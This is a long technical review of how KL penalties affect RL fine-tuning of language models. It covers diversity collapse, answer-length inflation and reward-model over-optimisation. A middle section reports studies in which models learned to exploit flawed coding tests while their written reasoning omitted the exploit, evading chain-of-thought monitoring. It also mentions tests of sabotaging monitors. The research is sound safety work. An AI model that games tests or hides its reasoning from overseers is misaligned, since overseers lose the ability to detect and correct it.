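The model seems to have settled on its program by luck. One seed ended with a pass@8 of 1.000, while another seed and nearly every run with other settings ended at 0.172. That is 22 of 128 problems, which would fit a single simple program that happens to work for those 22. Here the loss of variety also lowered accuracy, because the model could no longer find a better program by sampling.

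Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 did not prevent the collapse and raised average PCMD only from 0.004 to 0.008. We expected less drift with larger groups because of the simulations by Li and colleagues, but 24 responses are still few when a solution is rare.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability to prevent collapse. It claims that with this change, the KL term is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only determines how closely the policy follows the reference. A sweep with the modified reward could test this by checking whether variety survives at β = 0.

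### Is a narrow policy the correct optimum?

A different view is that training narrows the policy because the penalised objective has a narrow optimum. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the first version of a paper already discussed, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true under common settings. If so, an algorithm may lose diversity because it is optimising its objective correctly.

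*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse partly to low β, which magnifies small differences in reward between good answers. Its project page gives β = 0.001 as an example of a coefficient that leaves effectively one solution. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 22,000.

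Equally rewarded answers keep the proportions they had under the reference policy, so a correct answer that was a thousand times rarer than another remains a thousand times rarer at every β above zero.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference policy. For two answers with the same original reward, the bonus that makes them equally probable at the optimum is

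β·log( π_ref(common) / π_ref(rare) ).

For the answer that is a thousand times rarer, the bonus is 0.07 at β = 0.01 and would be 2.1 at β = 0.3, twice the usual reward for a correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method improved diversity without lowering quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

The first reason cannot explain the measured curves in ModeBench, because every correct answer there earns exactly 1. The second implies that, at every β above zero, PCMD should equal the reference policy's, which is about 0.91 in PantryPlan. The result at β = 0.3 is roughly that, but the average over three domains falls as β falls. Minority solution formats also declined as β fell in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Most of the loss in these sweeps therefore comes from training that does not reach the optimum.

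The second reason matters more when the reference policy is already narrow. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven commercial and open models on ModeBench and found an effective number of solutions between 1.17 and 1.47. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 32 difficult graph problems 512 times and gave an average of 1.72 different correct colourings per problem. If a team used a model like this as its reference policy, even a perfectly optimised penalty would preserve very little variety. To get more, the team would have to change the reward, as MARA does, or the reference policy.

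Some papers conclude more from the same formula than it supports. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference policy does. The premise is correct, but that probability can be as low as one in a billion, and in practice the policy will never produce a second solution that unlikely.

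By contrast, *SAGE* (2026) argues that the penalised objective concentrates probability on answers that the reference policy already favours and suppresses rare correct ones. With pass/fail rewards, however, the optimum keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers, so any sharpening among them must come from the training process. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states that GRPO collapses to a single high-reward answer despite the penalty. That may be true of runs with small coefficients, but the PantryPlan result at a coefficient of 0.3 is a clear exception.

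### Training for too long

A policy could also lose variety because training continues after it stops helping. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with eight responses per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

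Problems that the model answered correctly in seven or eight out of eight responses grew from 16.0% of the total training weight at first to 64.3% by the end. Further updates on these problems can add little accuracy, but they can still concentrate probability on the most common correct answers.

The argument goes further for pass@256. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/8, pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Chen and colleagues conclude that once even one of eight responses is correct, more training on the problem has essentially no value for pass@256. When they trained only on problems with no correct response, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256 progressively more.

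One success in eight does not guarantee that p is near 1/8. A problem with p = 0.5% produces at least one success in about 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so further training on it could still help. Pass@256 also does not measure variety. If a model replaces three correct methods with one and remains equally accurate on a problem, its pass@256 on that problem doesn't change. The decline must therefore come from problems on which correct answers became less likely, perhaps because habits that the model strengthened on other problems don't suit them.

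Overtraining and a weak penalty partly overlap as explanations, because stopping an unpenalised run early can give the same policy as training with a higher β. In ModeBench, training without a penalty at a quarter of the usual learning rate raised pass@8 from 0.325 to 0.429 in graph colouring and from 0.531 to 0.600 in PantryPlan. Diversity also rose, but only to 0.062 and 0.077 respectively. In PantryPlan, the penalty at 0.3 preserved far more diversity than the lower learning rate did.

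Longer runs could distinguish the two explanations. PCMD in PantryPlan should stay near 0.93 however long training continues if the penalty at 0.3 keeps variety stable, but should eventually fall if the penalty only slows the collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues extended training by half, but only without the penalty, when almost no variety was left.

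## Reasoning text that omits a learned exploit

The KL penalty can also preserve a behaviour that developers don't want. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (a *chain of thought*), and developers monitor this text for misconduct that the answer alone might not reveal. In two reports from 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, trained models that learned to cheat on coding tests. The models' written reasoning still read like an honest attempt at the problem more often when the penalty was on.

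The honest-sounding reasoning survived fine-tuning, but the code that follows it changed completely. The researchers could therefore apply the penalty to one part of the response at a time and learn more than they would from a sweep over β alone.

### Problems the models could hardly solve

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) set out to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to exploit flaws in their training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Anthropic had used its own models and environments, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with open ones.

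They trained the models on competition programming problems, leaving out those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved in a single try. The models in training could honestly solve fewer than 2% of the remaining problems. The environment had three deliberate flaws, each of which let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The system prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. Passing the tests in the required format earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning between the right tags earned 1. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

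Golechha and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and added a KL penalty to the loss. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, each at KL coefficients of β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to exploit the tests at most of these coefficients. In a further sweep on Olmo-32B, which added β = 0.1 and varied how the prompt described the flaws, lower coefficients made the model learn faster and more consistently.

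A penalty of this size could delay the exploit but not prevent it. An exploit earns about 4 points more than an honest failure, so at β = 0.02 the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of exploiting by exp(200).

### More omission with the penalty

While reading transcripts, the researchers noticed that a model would work through an algorithm in its reasoning and then submit code that exploited the tests. They call reasoning *unfaithful* when it doesn't match the answer, including when a model plans an exploit and then doesn't use it.

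In March, Golechha and colleagues compared β = 0 with β = 0.02 in one pair of runs on Olmo-32B and another on Olmo-7B. Mismatches were more common with the KL penalty in both pairs, but the researchers made no firm claim from so few runs.

The Olmo-7B pair is also hard to interpret. The report describes the two runs as exploiting the tests at similar rates, but one of its authors later told a reader that Golechha and colleagues had not found that Olmo-7B learned the exploit at β = 0 when the prompt described it. A model that never exploits the tests has no exploit to omit from its reasoning, so its mismatch rate would be low regardless of the penalty's effect. The share of *exploiting* responses that omit the exploit from their reasoning would be a safer measure.

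In a June follow-up, *Preliminary investigation*, UK AISI trained Olmo-32B with and without the penalty on three random seeds, keeping everything else the same. For every seed, mismatches were more common with the penalty. In a single pair of runs on another open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and close to 100% with it.

In these comparisons, a language model judged whether the reasoning matched the answer. Many of the March runs used a keyword search instead, which counts a model as mentioning an exploit even if the model only rejects it. The GPT-OSS models were also harder to score because they wrote two passages of reasoning in a row and described the exploit in only one of them.

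### How a small penalty changes the reasoning

UK AISI explains the effect by treating the penalty as a small extra reward on every token:

−β · log( π(token) / π_ref(token) ),

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. If the policy writes a token half the time and the reference policy would write it once in a thousand times, the token costs 0.02 × ln 500, or about 0.12 points. An exploit needs some unusual tokens in the code, and the 4 points for passing easily pay for them. Unusual tokens in the reasoning cost just as much, but they pay for themselves only if they make the exploit more likely.

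Suppose the reference policy plans an exploit in 5% of its reasoning texts. A policy that always plans one has a KL divergence from the reference of −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats, over the reasoning. At β = 0.02, the KL penalty is 0.06 points for that policy and about 0.001 points for one that never plans an exploit.

Early in training, the plan is worth far more than that. If exploit code follows 20% of the reasoning that plans it and only 0.01% of the rest, planning is worth about 0.8 points on average. The reward therefore reinforces the plan along with the exploit. As training continues, the exploit becomes a habit that no longer depends on the reasoning before it. Once it follows 99% of honest-sounding reasoning and all of the rest, planning is worth only 0.04 points, less than it costs. The penalty then moves the reasoning back towards what the reference policy would write. At β = 0 there is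 no such pressure, so the policy can keep the plans it learned early on. (These figures are illustrative and ignore the rescaling of rewards within each group.)

On this account, the penalty keeps the reasoning honest-sounding only late in training, when the reward has almost stopped working against it. The mismatch rate should therefore be low while the exploit is spreading and rise afterwards. UK AISI suggests that people with access to training data look for this sequence, where a model first reasons about an exploit and later uses it without that reasoning.

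Some direct evidence suggests that the exploit stops depending on the reasoning. A reader of the March report took one of the trained models that Golechha and colleagues had released and made it answer without reasoning. All 20 samples still exploited the tests. The model also failed badly at the actual problem, so the reasoning was still useful for solving it honestly.

Larger models may not need reasoning to learn the exploit. When UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini environments with known flaws, the models could almost always come up with an exploit without writing any reasoning. If an exploit took many steps to work out, the reward would depend on the reasoning, and a penalty worth a few hundredths of a point could not suppress that reasoning.

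### Why the optimal policy would mention the exploit

The formula for the optimal policy instead predicts that 99% of the responses that use the exploit also mention it. In the example, the reference policy plans an exploit and carries it out in 1% of responses (5% × 20%), and exploits the tests after honest-sounding reasoning in about 0.01% (95% × 0.01%). Both kinds of response earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps this ratio.

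The total divergence is lower for an exploit mentioned in the reasoning, because the code is then much more likely under the reference policy. It is 4.6 nats for a policy that always plans the exploit and then uses it, and 9.3 nats for one that always exploits after honest-sounding reasoning. But a KL penalty in the loss, as in GRPO, normally acts on each token separately, so its update to the reasoning tokens doesn't include their effect on the divergence of the code that follows. It only makes the reasoning more like the reference policy's.

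So how the penalty is applied may matter as much as its size. Subtracting it from the reward for the whole response could discourage the model from leaving an exploit out of its reasoning, if the reference policy's own rare exploits usually follow reasoning that mentions them. UK AISI did not test this, but the comparison would be useful because Zhao and colleagues also suspected that where the penalty was applied explained why PPO preserved minority solution formats and GRPO didn't.

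### How small is small?

At β = 0.02, the penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss in UK AISI's runs. It could still have a large effect on the reasoning text, because once the exploit works regardless of what the reasoning contains, the reward gradients on that text mostly cancel out, while the penalty gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

UK AISI also cites Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, for the claim that a penalty contributing 1% of the loss is enough to constrain a model. That paper doesn't report the penalty's share of the loss, and its coefficients were 5 and 10, hundreds of times larger than UK AISI's. The paper is better evidence that a penalty's effect depends on which tokens it covers.

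Vassoyan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step. They then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. Most failures came from a few tokens where the model had to copy one more digit than in its earlier training. With the ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the correct token often rose during training and then fell back to its starting value.

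They then weakened the penalty wherever the original model was unsure of the next token. They scored that model's certainty from 0 to 1 and multiplied the penalty by the score raised to the 150th power. A token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps 86% of its penalty, and one with 0.87 keeps practically none. With this change, the trained model learned the new task considerably better in the main comparison. When they tried other exponents, the improvement was slight and the error margins were wide.

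### Moving the penalty between reasoning and code

Changing β affects several things at once. In Olmo-32B, a lower β also made the model learn the exploit sooner, so the different reasoning at β = 0 and β = 0.02 could be a side effect of how early the model learned the exploit.

UK AISI addressed this by keeping the penalty on the code and removing it from the reasoning. About half of the reasoning then matched the answer, and the mismatch rate was roughly half what it had been with the full penalty. The table puts this next to the other Olmo-32B runs:

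| | No penalty on code | Penalty on code |
|---|---|---|
| **No penalty on reasoning** | Few or no mismatches | Mismatches in about 50% |
| **Penalty on reasoning** | Not tested | About twice as many |

Removing the penalty from only the reasoning tokens locates the source of the effect more precisely than changing β would. Omission dropped, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the penalty on those tokens. If the penalty increased omission only by slowing down the exploit, removing it from the reasoning should have made little difference, because the exploit is in the code, which still carried the full penalty.

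The missing run, which would apply the penalty only to the reasoning, would test this further. If the penalty acts directly on the reasoning, this run should produce nearly as many mismatches as the full penalty. It would also help with another weakness of the comparison, which is that removing the penalty from part of the response reduces the total penalty as well as changing where it applies.

The remaining 50% is harder to explain, since Olmo-32B had few or no mismatches when there was no penalty. The penalty on the code may have affected the reasoning indirectly through their shared parameters, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can change a model's reasoning in this way. Variation between runs could also explain some of it.

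### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

In another run, UK AISI kept the full penalty and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch. Nearly all of the reasoning then matched the answer, although the model still exploited the tests. The deduction is an eighth of the reward for passing, but about eight times what the model loses by planning an exploit in the earlier example.

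The model could therefore describe its exploits with the penalty on, and a modest reward was enough to make it do so. UK AISI measured divergence from the reference policy separately for reasoning and code. As expected, the reasoning diverged much less in the model that omitted its exploits than in the model rewarded for matching.

But the same judge set the reward and measured the result, so a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well with that judge without becoming more open in general. UK AISI raises the same concern and doesn't recommend the method without further study.

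### Conflicting rewards

UK AISI relates its results to a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. As UK AISI describes it, the framework divides the reward into one part that depends on the answer and a second that depends on the reasoning. The two parts conflict if reasoning that scores well on the second part cannot describe the computation needed for a good answer. Training on conflicting rewards should produce reasoning that hides what the model is doing.

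UK AISI's runs without the matching reward had no explicit reward for the content of the reasoning. Once the model had learned the format, every response earned the same points for correct tags. UK AISI argues that the KL penalty took the place of a content reward, because it favours reasoning the reference policy would have written, and the reference policy would usually have tried to solve the problem.

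The framework doesn't fit perfectly. If the exploit needs no written reasoning, the text omits no necessary computation, so by the definition above the two rewards are not strictly in conflict. If the exploit does need written reasoning, the rewards conflict, but the 4 points for passing would outweigh the penalty. Omission seems most likely between these cases, when the model needed written reasoning to discover the exploit but no longer needs it to carry out the exploit.

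UK AISI concludes that a company that says it doesn't train on its models' reasoning should also disclose whether it uses a KL penalty or anything else that affects the reasoning indirectly. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact fit. UK AISI's other examples include bonuses for varied output and training a model to match another model's token probabilities on its own responses.

### Omission without a penalty

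Reasoning can omit a learned exploit even without the KL penalty. At β = 0, about 70% of Qwen's reasoning failed to match its answers, so the penalty can account for at most the remaining 30 percentage points. UK AISI suggests that earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems had given Qwen a strong habit of writing honest-looking reasoning. Its omissions at β = 0 look like a behaviour that reinforcement fine-tuning did not change.

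The March runs may include another case. Golechha and colleagues also trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits, then ran reinforcement learning without mentioning the exploits in the prompt. A configuration mistake put the descriptions in the prompt as well for some of these models. In this mixed setting, Olmo-32B exploited the tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, while the other three models usually mentioned it.

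The March report doesn't give the KL coefficient, β, for the mixed runs. Those runs reused a training pipeline that fixed β at 0, so it was probably 0 here too. This is uncertain because the report's summary also mentions runs that applied a KL penalty to models trained on the documents. The run configurations would show which value was used.

If β was 0, the result fits the explanation based on habit. A model that already knows the exploits from its training data may use them from the start without planning, in which case the reward never reinforces planning. A β of 0 would also mean that developers can't rely on removing the penalty to keep the reasoning informative.

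Memorisation could also explain the omission, because the same three exploits work on every problem, so a model can memorise them. UK AISI doubts that memorisation alone causes omission, since Olmo-32B mentioned its exploits when there was no penalty. But the two can combine, because a model that has memorised an exploit can use it without reasoning about it, and the penalty then favours reasoning like the reference policy's. The penalty might have less effect if the exploits differed from problem to problem, since they would be harder to memorise.

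The evidence for the penalty's effect is strongest for Olmo-32B, where three seeds gave consistent results. The June comparisons include only β = 0 and β = 0.02, so they don't show whether omission increases gradually with the coefficient.

### Misalignment rates

UK AISI also tested whether the models behaved badly outside the coding problems. The model trained without a penalty and the one trained with a penalty and a reward for matching both mentioned the exploits in their reasoning, and both had misalignment rates about three times as high as models that omitted them. Since the penalty was on throughout the second model's training, the lack of a penalty can't be the only cause of the difference.

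UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons openly about cheating may learn a more general lesson from it than a model that has memorised a trick, which learns only that trick. If so, the models that are easier to monitor would also be more misaligned.

The absolute rates are low, however. In the March report, the average across the misalignment tests was 6.4% for Olmo-32B at β = 0 with the exploits described in the prompt. Most of the increase came from two tests, one on whether the model would sabotage a monitoring system and another on whether it would frame a colleague. For Olmo-7B, the average was almost the same with the penalty (4.3%) as without it (4.0%).

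The tests may also miss more misconduct in models that don't write down their motives. Golechha and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a judge then has less evidence of what the model is trying to do. Differences in detection could therefore account for part of the threefold difference.

The mixed runs don't fit the proposed trade-off well. Olmo-32B left its exploits out of its reasoning in those runs, and its misalignment rate still averaged 5.6%, close to the 6.4% in the ordinary run at β = 0. But training on the synthetic documents had already raised that rate before reinforcement learning began, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasoning either.

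## Answer length and over-optimisation under a learned reward model

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. A learned reward model can score answers higher for features that have little to do with quality, and length is the best-studied example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) raised the KL coefficient β as one of several attempts to stop answers from getting longer.

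### Three datasets and two coefficients

Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B with PPO in three settings, each with its own reward model:

- WebGPT has general questions, with human judgements of which answer is better.
- Stack has technical questions, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better.
- RLCD has conversations. A language model wrote both replies, one of them under an instruction designed to make it worse.

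The standard coefficient was 0.04. The stronger penalty used 0.12, because larger values interfered with convergence.

To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, one study sorted responses into 20-token bands and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. The weighted average of these differences is the part of the gain that a shift to longer answers can't explain.

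| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, β = 0.12 | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Average tokens, β = 0.04 | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Reward gain not due to length, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Reward gain not due to length, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

Answers grew on every dataset at both coefficients. On WebGPT, almost the entire reward gain at β = 0.04 came from writing more.

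The stronger penalty seems to have made WebGPT training less dependent on length, but the total reward gain shrank from 0.82 to 0.20, while the part unrelated to length barely changed (0.02 and 0.03). So the model made less use of length without making more use of anything else. (Final scores elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70 and 0.39, so the percentages are rough.)

Limits on output length distort some of these averages. The Stack answers were already close to the 256-token limit used in testing, so a lower β could not have lengthened them much. For WebGPT, answers were cut off at 156 tokens in training but at 256 in testing. The reward model therefore never scored text beyond 156 tokens, so the jump from 120 to 230 tokens probably exaggerates how strongly the reward favoured length.

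### Is length favoured by the reward?

If longer answers earn more reward, length should increase as β falls. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and reward across eight responses to the same prompt. It was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, so length should initially increase in all three.

WebGPT passes the test, with length rising from 100 to 120 to 230 tokens as the penalty weakens. Stack can't really be tested because of the limit. RLCD passes only in part, since length rose from 59 to 97 tokens and then stayed there when β fell to 0.04. The reward score still rose from 5.20 to 5.50 with that last drop in β, so the extra reward must have come from something other than length. Perhaps reward stopped increasing with length at around 95 tokens. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the relation between length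 and reward is nonlinear, which makes such a plateau plausible.

Singhal and colleagues did no run at β = 0 with the learned reward models, but they did remove the penalty in a separate experiment that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The average answer was 118 tokens with the penalty and 167 without it on WebGPT, and 98 and 163 on RLCD. This is a useful check on the method, because the reward was known to favour longer answers and removing the penalty did lengthen them. But the RLCD run without the penalty overshot its target of 120 tokens, so it can't have reached its optimum.

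In the same experiment, the reward favoured longer answers but didn't measure readability, which the penalty preserved. A panel of language models preferred the penalised RLCD model's answers to the original model's 64% of the time, but preferred the unpenalised model's only 51% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the reward. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. PPO then shortened answers from 203 to 148 tokens, and the panel preferred them to the standard PPO model's answers 57% of the time. A reward model trained to recognise harmless answers gave slightly lower scores to longer ones (correlation about −0.3), and training on it didn't increase length.

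Balancing the data did not work everywhere. On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62 and answers still grew, to 82 tokens. Where reward models acquire this preference and whether the reference policy's own outputs contribute to it are separate questions.

When the reward favours a behaviour, a higher β restrains the behaviour without correcting the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes more generally that optimisation within a smaller KL distance still targets the same faulty reward. On Singhal's datasets, the panel also judged the answers produced with the higher coefficient to be worse than standard PPO's.

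### Later evidence on length and style

The original finding has held up well with newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO increased the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. Chat answers can therefore improve without getting longer, at least on this benchmark.

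Recent studies rarely vary β and track a stylistic trait in the same experiment. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closest. Its plain PPO runs approached the maximum output length, while PPO with a KL penalty produced shorter answers. This agrees with the WebGPT result, but the paper compares two methods rather than a range of coefficients. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) does vary the coefficient, on a summarisation task and a dialogue task, but only to plot reward against realised KL.

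The reward-gap analysis by Shapira and colleagues is still the best evidence on sycophancy. Their formula multiplies the KL term by 1/β, so a larger β means a *weaker* penalty, which matters when comparing their results with other work.

It is also unclear whether a tighter constraint makes length more or less important. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. RLCD fits this pattern, since a larger share of the gain was related to length under the stronger penalty, but WebGPT shows the opposite.

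Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, kept β at 0.02 and changed the reward instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four seeds for each setting. The deduction shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

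Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels. A researcher looking only at those runs could reasonably have classified expressed confidence as left alone by training. Once the reward changes, that classification no longer holds. If c is the deduction per token, the covariance that drives confidence becomes

Cov(confidence, reward) − c · Cov(confidence, length).

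Suppose the first term is close to zero and confident answers tend to be shorter, perhaps because hedging adds words. The second covariance is then negative, so subtracting it makes the total positive and training increases confidence.

### A gold reward model in place of human raters

Longer answers would be harmless if they were also better. Finding out when a higher reward stops meaning a better answer requires measuring true quality at many points during training, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges.

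This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues treated the response it scored higher as the better one, and labelled 100,000 pairs this way. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They used PPO to optimise a GPT-3 model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model without using those scores in training.

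The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(policy || initial policy).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and further training then lowers the gold model's score. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak was higher and came later. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the study its closest precedent, but notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

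Most of these runs had no reference-policy penalty. In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several KL coefficients against a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty stopped the policy at a lower realised KL, but at any given KL the gold score was about the same as without a penalty. They concluded that, for the gold score, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

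At the same realised KL, the proxy score was higher in runs with a penalty than in runs without one. This is expected in theory, because the optimal policy at a given β has the highest average reward of any policy with the same KL from the reference. But the gold score was no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

Readers asked about this in the discussion below leogao's forum post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*. One pointed out that the penalised and early-stopped policies must differ, even if the gold model scores them equally. The reply was a guess that runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that something odd happens during the extra steps. The runs might exploit the proxy further in those steps, in which case the difference would disappear with a good enough reward model.

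The equivalence is also uncertain. In the paper, the researchers warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They added in the discussion that it had failed with other settings, although they had also reproduced it in other environments. They based the claim on the overlap of the plotted curves and were less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

PPO's clipping may matter here too, because it limits each step away from a recent policy. Gao and colleagues note that this makes the distance from the initial policy grow much more slowly. The indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

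### Retained, or just trained less?

If a penalty acts like early stopping, a behaviour may survive at high β because the policy has moved less overall. Almost any behaviour of the initial policy would then survive, regardless of whether or how strongly the reward disfavours it.

Brevity on WebGPT is a good example. Answers stayed short at β = 0.12, which looks like anchoring, since short answers earned less and the stronger penalty preserved them. But two interventions that left β at 0.04 had almost the same effect:

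| WebGPT run | Average tokens | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | −0.45 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 |
| Higher coefficient (0.12) | 120 | −0.06 |
| Rescaled reward | 128 | −0.05 |
| No updates from long answers | 127 | −0.13 |

The last three runs ended with similar lengths and rewards. Rescaling the reward partly amounts to changing β, but leaving out the long answers does not, and it had about the same effect. Answer length therefore seems to depend on the total amount of optimisation, however the researchers limited it. The higher coefficient did preserve short answers, but there is no sign that it did so better than any other way of limiting the reward would have.

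A policy can be "trained less" even if the run was long enough. In Gao's experiments, the KL distance levelled off under the stronger penalties, so more steps would probably not have moved those policies further. In Singhal's standard runs, the distance usually fell during the second half of training. A behaviour could survive indefinitely in such a run, but we can learn little about that particular behaviour from its survival unless others changed more at the same distance. This is why it is useful to compare runs at equal realised KL.

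Gao's result also doesn't guarantee that two runs at the same KL distance show the same behaviours. The gold-score curves overlapped, so the runs were equal in quality by that measure, but their proxy scores differed. A feature that raises the proxy score but not the gold score could be more common in the penalised run. Length is an obvious candidate, since Gao and colleagues mention policies writing very long answers where short ones would have been better. This is a guess, because they measured only reward in the penalty comparison.

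In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in the score. They penalise large gradients, rather than distance from a fixed model, to steer training away from such peaks, and report better results than with a KL penalty in RLHF and in mathematics. They also study *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. With resets, β no longer measures the pull towards the original model. If a behaviour has disappeared before a reset, the penalty afterwards helps to keep it from returning.

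### Errors that no coefficient can contain

Staying close to the reference policy doesn't always limit the harm from a faulty reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether it does depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors.

Suppose the reward is the true value of a response plus an error, and the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while being no more useful than the reference policy.

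Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference policy, so one response in a million scores above 1,000. A new policy produces such responses one time in a thousand and is otherwise unchanged. The average reward rises by at least about 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats. Even at β = 100, the penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain. If the new policy instead produces responses that score above a million, one time in a million, the average reward rises by at least as much and the divergence is only about 0.00001 nats.

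With a light-tailed reward, targeting rarer and more extreme responses doesn't reduce the divergence needed for a given gain. For example, if the probability of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, a gain of about 1 always requires a divergence of about 1 nat.

The formula for the optimal policy also fails in the heavy-tailed case. It divides by Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), and this average is infinite at every β. The penalised objective therefore has no finite maximum, however large the coefficient.

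Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see whether this happens in practice. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on the random sequences. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be more than 13 nats.

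So these models don't seem prone to the failure. Real reward models also can't be strictly heavy-tailed, because they score texts of limited length, though very large errors could have nearly the same effect. The theorem shows only that harmful low-divergence policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing. A bounded reward, such as pass/fail, rules out the problem.

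They are more worried about recipes that adjust β to hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Once a policy earns most of its reward from rare, extreme responses, it can make those responses more extreme and still stay within the target by letting its other responses get worse.

For light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that the true value of the optimal policy's responses grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that this value has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it. They acknowledge that independence seems not to hold in practice. Length can link the errors to the true value, because a longer answer can be more informative and also receive more credit than it deserves.

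A sweep could easily miss a heavy-tailed failure. In the example above, 99.9% of the policy's responses are the same as before, so a test of 1,000 responses would contain about one exploitative response. Every ordinary habit would appear to have survived and the realised KL would be close to zero, although nearly all of the reward improvement came from responses that the test hardly sampled.

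## Reward models trained on the reference policy's outputs

Setting the KL coefficient β to zero removes the reference policy from the training objective. In RLHF, however, the reward model has usually learned from responses generated by the reference policy, so that policy's behaviours can still carry over to the trained policy through the reward. A sweep over β can't detect this, because every run uses the same reward model.

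### How the reward model learns

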